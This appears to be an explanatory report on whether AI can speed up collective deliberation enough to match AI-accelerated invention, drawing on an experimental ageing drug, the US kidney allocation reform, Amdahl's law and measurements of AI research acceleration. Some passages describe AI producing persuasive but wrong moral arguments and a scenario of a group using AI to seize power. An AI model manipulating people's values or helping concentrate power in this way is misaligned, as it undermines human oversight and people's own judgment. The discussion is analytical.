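# Whether AI-accelerated deliberation can keep pace with AI-generated options

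## What the question asks and where it came from

When a new treatment, weapon or kind of institution becomes possible, people have to work out what it does, argue over whether they want it and write rules for it, which often takes years or decades. Several researchers expect advanced AI to shorten the time it takes to invent things far more than the time it takes to decide about them. Some of these researchers hope that AI can speed up the deciding too. Whether it can, and whether people would still be the ones deciding if it did, are questions for AI governance, political theory and moral philosophy.

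### A lung drug that might slow ageing

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, the company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, while the industry usually needs three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution with the 18-month figure because it is self-reported. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Doctors consider about 80 millilitres the smallest change that makes a difference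 to a patient.

In September 2026 the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, reported another result from the same trial in *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*. The researchers ran blood samples from 42 of the patients, whose average age was 67, through six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from the proteins in their blood. All six estimates fell in patients on the drug and barely moved, or rose slightly, in patients on the placebo. At one dose, four of the clocks showed a drop of between 2.71 and 3.46 years after four weeks, according to Qazinform's *AI-designed drug may slow signs of human aging*.

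The numbers describe proteins in blood and don't show that anyone became three years younger. The trial lasted twelve weeks and everyone in it had a lung disease, so the researchers could not cleanly separate an effect on ageing from an effect on the lungs. The dose that helped the lungs most did not produce the strongest response on the ageing clocks, which suggests that the two effects differ. A larger trial began in July 2026 with about 320 patients in China, but it will test the drug only against the lung disease. International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* points out that nobody has yet shown that any therapy extends healthy human life.

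So a drug that slows ageing in healthy people does not exist, and rentosertib may never become one. But suppose that it, or some successor, does work. A society would then have a good deal to find out and decide:

- Does the drug lengthen healthy life, or does it only change the readings? In healthy 40-year-olds, direct proof could take decades.
- What does it do to people who take it for thirty years instead of twelve weeks?
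- Is ageing a condition that doctors should treat at all?
- Who gets the drug first, and who pays?
- What happens to pension ages, inheritance, and the careers of judges and rulers who no longer grow frail on the old schedule?
- May a person refuse it without trouble from an insurer or an employer?

Biologists can answer the questions about lifespan and side effects, given time, but a country can't settle by experiment how to share out extra years of life. It may also face that choice before anyone has prepared for it. *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* treats pulmonary fibrosis as a way to test drugs against ageing in general, and lists several that companies have already put into trials. Such a drug could reach pharmacies as a lung medicine, and healthy people could start asking their doctors for it, before any parliament had debated the matter.

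In this report, an *option* is something a society could newly do, such as a treatment, weapon, institution or way of living, and so must adopt, regulate or refuse. Treating damaged lungs with rentosertib and giving it to healthy people are separate options, because the reasons for and against them are so different.

*Collective deliberation* is how a group gathers facts, exchanges reasons, weighs values and reaches a settlement. Clinical trials, public hearings, newspaper columns and family arguments all contribute to it, and parliamentary debate is only a small part.

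A *settlement* is a reasoned collective decision on an option that is stable enough to act on and open to later revision. If a country debated the ageing drug, licensed it for people over sixty, paid for it out of taxes, kept a register of everyone who took it and promised to review the decision in ten years, it would have reached a settlement. A ban with a review date would also be a settlement. If the legislature did nothing while rich people bought the drug abroad, the country would have a policy of sorts but not a settlement.

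*Judgment* means weighing the reasons on each side and reaching a view about what to do, where different reasons could have led to a different view. A health minister who signs a drug licence only because an adviser put it on the desk has authorised the drug but left the judgment to the adviser.

Drugs are in one respect an easier case, because the law already requires a long wait before they can be sold. Bringing a drug through every stage of clinical trials takes about a decade and more than $1 billion on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). Saving two or three years at the design stage leaves most of that wait in place, which gives everyone else time to think. Even so, *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, warns that AI-generated candidates may soon come faster than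 the old regulatory system can handle. People can start using a new persuasion technique or a new kind of AI companion without any such wait.

### Three statements of the problem

The worry is older than today's AI systems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, set it out in a short post called "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", dated 16 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). Much AI safety research is about *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. Dai argued that alignment would not be enough, because those people might fail even if the AI did not.

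His argument starts from a familiar weakness of machine learning: a trained system tends to do well on cases like those in its training but can go badly wrong on unfamiliar ones, a problem known as distributional shift. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are any more reliable, since people formed them in a narrow range of circumstances. An aligned AI might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that "their moral development can't keep up", and their values might then produce answers that are close to random. The ageing drug illustrates this. Most people have some sense of when an old person has had a fair share of life and should make way for the young, but they got that sense in a world where almost nobody lives past 100. They may well have an answer about someone who will live to 150, but it is not obvious why anyone should trust it.

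Dai also feared options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of today's addictive games. He feared too that an AI sincerely trying to help might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. (The other problem in his title is people deliberately using their own AIs to manipulate the values of others.) He granted that new technology would cause some of this trouble without AI, but in his view AI speeds up the technologies more than the understanding of how to handle them safely.

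A commenter under the post objected that humans, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai partly agreed. He thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would reach correct judgments given enough time and discussion with other well-meaning people, but said it can often be wrong in the short or even medium run. The need for time matters here because fast invention leaves too little of it for that reasoning and discussion.

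He also described how an AI that tries to help would face choices it could not resolve without its user, and might not know how to ask about them without distorting the user's values. A very cautious system would stall or settle for poor but safe-looking choices, while a less cautious one might cause the damage it was trying to avoid.

Six years later, the concern had shifted from people's values to how quickly governments can act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. By their estimate, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI systems could supply would, on current trends, grow about 25-fold a year. If those rates held, total research effort would grow about thirteenfold in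 the year after AI's contribution matched the human one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up some activities much more than others, a mismatch they illustrate by imagining the last century at ten times its speed. Mathematics and computational biology would advance much faster, drug development less so because it needs slow experiments, and human thought, conversation and learning would hardly speed up at all. People would therefore face hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession" about new weapons, whether digital minds have rights, and who may claim the resources of space.

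MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, once people have built it and made sure it is aligned. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it much better. But some decisions will come up before any AI is good enough to help with them. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and a clever AI adviser may not shorten that by much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the power. For example, two rival countries might each agree now to share the gains from AI, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

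They therefore want people to start building AI tools for decision-making now. These include assistants that check claims and arguments in real time, forecasters that beat the best humans, policy advisers, tutors for politicians and systems that help groups decide. They also want more time and discuss ways to slow the whole process down. They expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to remain the bottleneck even with superintelligent advisers.

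Andreas Stuhlmüller gave the question its catchiest form in an October 2025 talk at The Curve, an AI conference. He is cofounder and chief executive of Elicit, which makes AI software for searching and interpreting scientific literature. The written version of the talk, Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, splits the question into a "fast enough" part and a "wise enough" part.

He describes a picture common among people who expect powerful AI soon. In that picture, once AI does AI research, superintelligence may be only six to twelve months away, so tools for better reasoning need to be well on their way by then. He sets no threshold for wisdom, but wants people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to get things done in it or to wreck it.

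Most of the talk is about tools that people could build. A user might type "What would happen if California tried to secede from the US?" and get a branching set of forecasts, with a probability on each branch. A label beside every social media account might show how truthful its owner has been, based on 300 checked claims. A mediator might talk to every member of a group in parallel, carry relevant information between them and help them reach a decision they can all accept. Stuhlmüller thinks that people can build many of these tools with today's AI, and that getting them into use may matter more than building them.

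Stuhlmüller answers his own question with "I don't know the answer." He is a little more hopeful in Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a first-person profile, where he says he thinks understanding can keep up if people build AI systems that are systematic, transparent and truth-seeking. He runs a company that makes such tools, so some optimism is to be expected, though "I don't know" is more cautious than a sales pitch would be.

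Dai was worried about values, MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about institutions, and Stuhlmüller about understanding. A society could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a country might have excellent forecasts of how a drug that slows ageing would affect pensions, and a parliament able to pass a law in a week, while its citizens still had no settled idea of what a fair length of life is.

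### The hopeful case and the objection

The hopeful case is that AI can speed up decisions about what to do with an invention for the same reason it speeds up invention, which is that much of the work is cognitive. To make these decisions, people gather evidence, predict consequences, compare arguments and look for terms that others can accept.

The objection is that people can match the speed of machines only by relying on conclusions they have no time to check. They would then merely be approving the machines' judgments. Worse, the systems advising them may be the same ones that produced the options.

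Rentosertib is a mild example of that last worry. Insilico designed the drug and also contributed to the six ageing clocks, alongside teams at Harvard Medical School, Oxford and Peking University. This matters little here, since all six estimates moved in the same direction and a sceptic could discard Insilico's contribution. But the sceptic can do so only because other groups had built their own clocks.

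The hopeful case and the objection can both be true, because the first is about how long deliberation takes and the second is about who does the judging. A citizens' panel on the ageing drug, for example, would once have needed three years. If an AI system read every trial report, forecast the pension costs, sorted ten thousand public comments and drafted a recommendation in one afternoon, the panel could approve the draft that evening. Deliberation would then be enormously faster, but nobody on the panel would have weighed anything.

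Suppose the same panel instead has three months with the same material. The members question the forecasts, argue about fairness, and send the draft back and change it. They have exercised judgment and still finished in a twelfth of the time it took before. So the hopeful case may hold up to some speed and the objection beyond it, and much then depends on what that speed is and how quickly new options arrive. Three months would be ample if AI research produced one ageing drug in a decade, but if it produced something equally important every week, about thirteen more would be waiting when the panel finished with the first.

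## What keeping pace would require

If a panel needs three months to decide on each drug and a new one arrives every week, undecided cases pile up, and half the country may already be taking a drug by the time the panel reaches it. These two problems need different solutions, and a society can have either problem without the other.

### Throughput and latency

The *arrival rate* is the number of options needing a collective decision that become available in a year, and *throughput* is the number a society can settle in a year. Over any long period, throughput has to match the arrival rate, or a backlog grows each year by the difference.

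*Latency* is the time from an option's appearance to its settlement, including any time in a queue. Each option also has a window, the time before it becomes hard to reverse because people depend on it, have built other things around it or have copied it too widely to recall. An option's latency must be shorter than its window.

Suppose fifty options appear in a country each year and the country settles fifty, but each one takes eight years. About 400 are under discussion at any moment, and because that number never grows, the committees seem to be keeping up. But if a new kind of AI companion becomes part of daily life for millions of people within three years, the country will settle it five years too late. More committees would not help, because the country already settles as many options as appear and needs instead to settle each one faster.

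Now suppose the country settles only forty of the fifty, with six months of work on each, and every option has a window of twenty years. The backlog grows by ten a year, so throughput is too low. Yet after a decade a new option waits only two and a half years, and the delay would take almost eighty years to reach twenty years. Because the queue never stops growing, low throughput eventually makes latency too high, but people can postpone that for a long time by taking the options with the shortest windows first.

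### A backlog, worked through

In a hypothetical society, ten new options arrive each year and people settle all ten. AI then raises the number of new options to 100 a year and makes deliberation four times as productive, so people settle 40. A fourfold gain would be a large improvement for most parliaments, but here it leaves 60 options unsettled each year, and the backlog reaches 300 after five years.

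At 40 a year, people would need seven and a half years to clear those 300, so a new option waits that long before anyone looks at it. In the old, slow society it would not have waited at all, which means settlements now come years later even though deliberation is four times faster.

People don't have to settle everything in advance, though. They can try a new teaching method in twenty schools and drop it if the children learn less. Suppose that 70 of every 100 options are reversible enough to try without settling them first. People can settle 40 in the time it takes 100 to arrive, so they can handle the other 30 without a backlog. If they didn't separate out the reversible options, they would have to speed up deliberation by another factor of two and a half to avoid a backlog.

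### Who decides what people can undo

This approach then depends on sorting the options correctly, a judgment somebody has to make 100 times a year. Suppose the sorters wrongly pass one in ten of the 30 hard-to-reverse options as safe to try. Three options a year then become entrenched without a settlement, or fifteen in five years. The sorters could lower that number by sending every doubtful case to the queue, but the queue has only ten free places a year, so the backlog returns once they send it more than ten of the 70 reversible options. Trials that go wrong also take up some of those ten places, because people have to decide what to do about them.

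The two kinds of mistake differ greatly in how much harm they can do. If a good teaching method is queued needlessly, some children miss a few years of better lessons, but if somebody releases a self-spreading engineered organism, there may be no way to get it back. That is a reason to queue an option when in doubt, as long as the queue has room.

It is not obvious who should do the sorting. The developer usually knows the option best but gains most from a verdict that lets it sell immediately. A regulator has less to gain but gets much of its information from the developer. An AI system could sort a hundred cases in an hour, but the company selling the options may have built it, and people may be unable to check its advice.

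No one can simply look up whether an option is reversible, because that depends on what people do once a trial has begun. One patient can stop taking an ageing drug at any time, but a country can't easily stop once thirty million people take it and the pension age has risen to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early decisions about technical protocols and liability law still shape the internet. In the 1970s, people sorting options by reversibility would probably not have picked out a method for moving data between computers for slower deliberation.

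Since much of the trouble comes from scale, a society could make more options reversible by running trials with a limited number of users, a fixed end date and somebody with the power to stop them. This would suit a drug or a school reform, but it would do little for anything that copies itself or that others can copy freely, such as a pathogen or software.

### The last century in ten years

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold speed-up of the last century, which starts in 1925, pilots first cross the Pacific without stopping late that year, and people walk on the moon by mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

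Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had had to decide in twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was worried about latency. Throughput was hardly a problem, because the American government had one overriding question to settle.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. The damage comes from uneven acceleration, because speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. In another version of their thought experiment, the century lasts as long as usual and has all the same inventions, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

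That version assumes that human deliberation does not speed up at all, contrary to the hopeful case. With the fourfold gain from the backlog example, people would be awake for six hours and forty minutes a day, and the missile crisis would last about five days. That is much better than 31 hours, but still almost eight days less than the Kennedys had.

### Which decisions can wait for superintelligence

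One way to shorten the queue is to postpone hard cases until aligned superintelligence can help. This is safe if an option's window stays open until that help arrives and people have had time to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to be roughly true of nanotechnology and of technology that reshapes human preferences, both of which they think will come late. They give several reasons why other decisions can't wait.

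Before superintelligent AI exists to help, a small group could use AI of only middling ability to seize a country or an AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. This is the strongest reason given for not waiting for that help, because even perfect advice is useless to people who no longer have a say in decisions.

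Early rules also tend to last. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect the size of the drone armies that countries build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

People also need time to learn and to change jobs. If humans are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will decide partly from what they already know and believe. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so many of those in charge at the crucial moment will have taken their posts earlier. Procurement or privacy rules may also prevent them from using the best AI, or they may prefer advisers who are loyal and agree with them.

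The essay also argues that rivals might agree to share the gains from AI before anyone has won, because a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. A government that thinks it is far ahead has much less reason to agree, and a government that is far ahead probably knows it.

Postponing decisions can itself require a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give people time to work out, with superintelligent help, how to govern the settlement of space. Countries would have to reach this difficult agreement early in order to postpone many others.

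### From an idea to something people can do

All of this matters less if the arrival rate of options does not rise tenfold. An AI system might sketch a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but a drug becomes an option only when somebody could give it to patients, which takes experiments, factories and usually a regulator's permission. Insilico designed rentosertib quickly, but the trials have gone on for years since. Counting new ideas would therefore greatly overstate the arrival rate in medicine.

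MacAskill and Moorhouse account for some of this. In their model, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A century of progress in a decade then requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still only about a thousandth of the growth in that scenario. They also expect AI to get more out of each experiment, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation.

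The allowance for experiments is a round number they assume, and much depends on it. Their century of progress is also an average across all fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply most of it even if medicine did not advance. Parliaments rarely have to make decisions about mathematical results, so a century's progress that consisted mostly of mathematics might bring far fewer collective decisions than the last century did.

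Some options, however, are themselves software, such as an AI companion or a tool for breaking into computers. People can use these almost as soon as they are built, and copying them is easy, so the window for deliberating about them is short.

Even software takes longer to reach people than to write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers chose for themselves when to adopt AI tools, so the researchers compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They looked at autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer and agents that work on their own. With all three in use, the gains shrank at almost every step from writing code to releasing it:

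| What the researchers counted | Amount with AI tools, compared with 1 without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users. Many of them may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The data were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

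The researchers blame the shrinkage on human work further down the line, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. Some arithmetic shows what that means. If *X* is the AI's output, *H* is human effort and both have equal weight (a simplifying assumption), then the output of one stage is

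*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is also 1. From there, doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21%, and making *X* infinite raises *Y* by only 26%, because people have no more hours than before. If this holds in other fields, a tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment is the wrong kind of correction, because no amount of extra AI research would get past the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that robots and simulations can eventually replace the human effort, which would remove the limit.

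Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that software may be a poor guide to other fields. They could judge quality only indirectly and did not cover software that companies write for their own use. Later AI tools may also need less human review.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build on them, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. New methods may appear every month, but hospitals, courts and factories change more slowly. When factories first got electric motors, owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

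The GitHub study is consistent with this. Still, AI has spread quickly in some places. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But AI companies are among the keenest adopters of AI, and a hospital would have good reasons to adopt it more slowly.

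A more serious reply is that some options matter before they spread. Only four countries had nuclear weapons by 1962, and that was enough for the Cuban missile crisis. Slow diffusion gives people more time to decide about AI doctors or AI teachers, where the harm grows with the number of users. It gives them little extra time to decide about options that a single user can make dangerous, such as a new weapon held by one army or a new means of mass surveillance run by one government.

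### How fast AI research is speeding up

If AI is going to sharply raise the rate at which new options arrive, an early sign should be faster progress in AI itself. A more capable model is itself an option, and it can help people produce others. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

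That figure describes who does the work but not how much faster it goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating that question inside Anthropic and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

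Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. This figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people may well overrate a tool they enjoy using. Their estimate was also about half as high a few months earlier, when they had a weaker model, so the figure does not cover the whole year. Even so, the gap between twelve and 1.9 looks similar to the gap between lines of code and releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the bottleneck inside the company.

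METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did not find any significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this finding properly, because METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

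The estimate also depends on models the public has never seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump in otherwise steady progress. He thinks that interpretation is untenable once the internal models are included, and notes that Anthropic's own recent estimates had already risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7.

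Anthropic's official position has moved in the same direction. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, and until recently the company had found no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

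*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the doubling threshold met on 10 November. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest released model that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the declaration concerns where the research is heading and the documentation concerns a single model.

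None of these figures measures how fast options arrive, but they suggest how far the example's tenfold rise is from anything researchers have measured. If options in every field increased only as much as software releases did, ten a year would become thirteen. If they increased as much as the pace of Anthropic's models did, ten would become nineteen. A society that could settle forty a year could handle either number. It would have trouble if progress in AI kept accelerating and the other fields followed, but there is much better evidence for continued acceleration in AI than for the other fields following.

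The other way to close the gap is to slow the arrival of new options. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, partly to allow time for public deliberation. He proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

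## The parts of deliberation that depend on human time

The time people could gain by deciding faster depends on which parts of a deliberation AI can shorten. A useful test case is a US reform of the rules for who gets a donated kidney, completed before today's AI existed. Its organisers left dated records, the question was partly technical and partly moral, and people working on a later reform of the same rules have had far faster computing.

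### Who should get a kidney

In July 2012, 92,696 people in the United States were on the waiting list for a kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, gave priority mostly to whoever had waited longest. As a result, kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to patients with few years left, while young patients got kidneys that soon wore out and then needed another transplant themselves. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, the board ordered a full review in 2003.

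At first, the reformers favoured ranking patients by "life years from transplant", the extra years each could expect to live with the kidney instead of on dialysis. In February 2007 they presented the idea to hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors at an airport hotel in Dallas, with a chart of who would gain and lose. People in their twenties would get 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the plan would punish him for having kept his kidneys working for decades by looking after himself.

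After many such objections, the committee turned to matching donors and patients by age. It published that idea in February 2011 and heard in August that the idea might break a federal law against age discrimination. In September 2012 it proposed a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys would go first to the fifth of adults expected to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time would still count for most patients, but it would start when they began dialysis, so people whose doctors had listed them late would no longer lose out.

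This reform took about eleven years, from the board's order to 4 December 2014, when the new rules took effect. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, admire the process and say its only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. They cite David Robinson, who wrote a book about the reform, but his dates give a little over half that. In a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published as *Voices in the Code*, Robinson describes a decade of debate between about 2004 and 2014. *Evolution of an Algorithm* (Stanford HAI, 2020), a report on his research, dates the reform from 2003 to late 2014. Formica, the committee's chair, called it over ten years of work in *Time for a Change*.

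### Seven steps

Gathering evidence is largely reading and counting, which AI does quickly. It could read every published study of kidney transplant survival in an afternoon. But no one can know that a transplanted kidney lasts fifteen years until a patient has lived with one that long, and some facts aren't in any database until a person asks a patient about them.

AI can probably speed up the prediction of effects more than any other part of deliberation. The kidney committee ran more than 50 simulations of possible rules, and its final proposal was estimated to add 8,380 years of life for each year's supply of kidneys. People still had to choose what the simulations should count. They also had to decide how many of those extra years to give up so that older patients kept a fair chance, which simulation could not determine.

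Organisers can use AI to translate documents, answer questions at any hour and sort the replies from people affected. But a patient still has to find out that the rules are changing, work out what the change would mean and make time to respond. Robinson points out that an invitation to take part is also a burden, especially for people who are poor or ill. Organisers of public budget meetings in Brazil have provided childcare and food to help people take part. Robinson doesn't think the transplant world handled this burden particularly well.

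When people exchange reasons, AI can save time on summarising and drafting but much less on the exchange itself. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common positions for groups, took seconds to produce a draft, while human mediators needed minutes. A round on one question still lasted about fifteen minutes because people had to write their views, then read and rank the drafts.

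People also need time to reflect. Robinson began his research assuming that public opinion already existed and organisers only had to collect it. He found instead that participants gradually changed one another's minds about what would be fair. An AI system can supply a good objection immediately, but the person who hears it may want to sleep on it or talk to a sister who is on dialysis. Nobody has established how much of that time people need.

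To authorise a decision, someone with the legal power to do so must vote for it or sign it. AI can draft the text and look for conflicts with existing law, but officials have to give notice, meet and answer for the result. Almost two years passed between the end of public comments on the kidney proposal and the first day of the new system, though some of that time went on preparations that better software might have shortened. Robinson also notes that a court later settled other important questions about transplants within days, so human authority alone evidently doesn't require years.

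Finally, people have to learn from the results. Computers can check the data daily, but the effects still take time to appear. Stewart, Wilk and Klassen, in *KAS Turns Four*, examined the new kidney system nearly four years after it began, partly to see whether its early effects had stabilised. Hospitals also adapt to new rules, sometimes in ways that help them more than their patients, so Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, want designers to consider how transplant centres will respond. A simulation built on the hospitals' old behaviour can miss this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that institutions' usual way of learning, by trial and error over human lifetimes, will be too slow once technology accelerates.

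### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers ran into a similar limit when they added processors to their machines. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, and the rest has to run in order. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967. It applies to any process in which some of the work speeds up and the rest doesn't.

Let *f* be the *human-limited share*, the fraction of a deliberation's original elapsed time that AI cannot shorten because people must read, talk, reflect, live with results or authorise. Let *s* be the number of times faster that everything else becomes. If the process originally took one unit of time, the human part still takes *f* and the rest now takes (1 − *f*)/*s*. The whole deliberation therefore speeds up by a factor of

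1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the original time taken by people's part. If that fraction is a tenth, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster.

Suppose that *f* was 0.3 in the kidney reform and that AI would make everything else 50 times faster. Nobody has measured either number. The reform would take 0.3 + 0.7/50 = 0.314 of its original time, a speed-up of about 3.2. Its eleven years would shrink to about three and a half, and infinitely fast AI would save only two more months. With the same values, a 20-year process, the figure Tessler and colleagues give, would take about 6.3 years.

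The result depends heavily on *f*:

| Human-limited share (*f*) | Speed-up when *s* = 50 | Highest possible speed-up | New length of an eleven-year process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 20 | 9 months |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 | 1.3 years |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 years |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.7 years |

If *s* is 50, a tenfold speed-up requires *f* to be about 8% or less. In an eleven-year process, all the reading, meeting, reflecting and voting would then have to take less than eleven months.

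The records of the kidney reform give some clues to the value of *f*, but not enough to calculate it. The public had twelve weeks to comment on the final proposal, about 2% of the eleven years, and the Dallas forum lasted a day. If those were the only parts that needed human time, *f* would be tiny. But most of that time passed between such events, while committee members analysed, drafted, argued, waited for the next meeting and changed their minds. Nobody recorded how much time each of these took.

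The value of *f* also depends on when deliberation is counted as finished. The first four years under the new rules came after the settlement, so they did not delay it. But if deliberation is complete only when people know enough to revise what they decided, it took fifteen years, and those four years alone make *f* about 27%. Better prediction might replace some of that waiting.

### A simulator 1,400 times faster

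OPTN has since been working on another reform, continuous distribution, which would combine everything relevant about a patient into a single score. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a new simulator built for this work. It simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, while the old one took more than six hours.

By a rough estimate, the new simulator would have saved little time in the earlier reform. If each of the reform's 50 or so simulations took six hours, together they took about twelve and a half days of computing, or 0.3% of the eleven years. Preparing the runs and interpreting the results must have taken people much longer, and the new simulator doesn't do that work.

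The researchers used the extra speed to look at thousands of possible policies, and gave committee members a website for exploring the results. This may well lead to a better policy, but it also gives people more to consider. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this increase because it assumes a fixed amount of work.

The reform itself has taken years. OPTN asked the transplant community to rank its values in the autumn of 2021. More than three years later, it was still working with researchers on how to score and weigh ten attributes of patients (OPTN, 2025). The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, then ordered a pause in related work on continuous distribution (HRSA, *A Year in Review*). It had reviewed cases in which organs went to patients out of the official order and wanted those problems fixed first.

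The lung reform took about five years, less than half as long as the kidney reform. OPTN began overhauling the allocation rules for all organs in 2018, and the lung rules took effect on 9 March 2023. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how researchers used machine learning, simulation and optimisation to help design the lung rules. But lungs are a different problem, and the organisers could draw on what they had learned from kidneys, so it would be wrong to credit the software with the whole difference.

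The new rules did not end the deliberation about lungs either. After 2023, more lungs went to patients out of order, and HRSA announced that people could comment on proposed corrections until July 2026. OPTN's board approved an emergency change on 20 November 2025 to address inequities in who received lungs, but it was still not in force twelve weeks later (OPTN, 2026). That seems long for an emergency change, and the delay was probably not spent on deliberation.

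### Governments that use AI to consult and legislate

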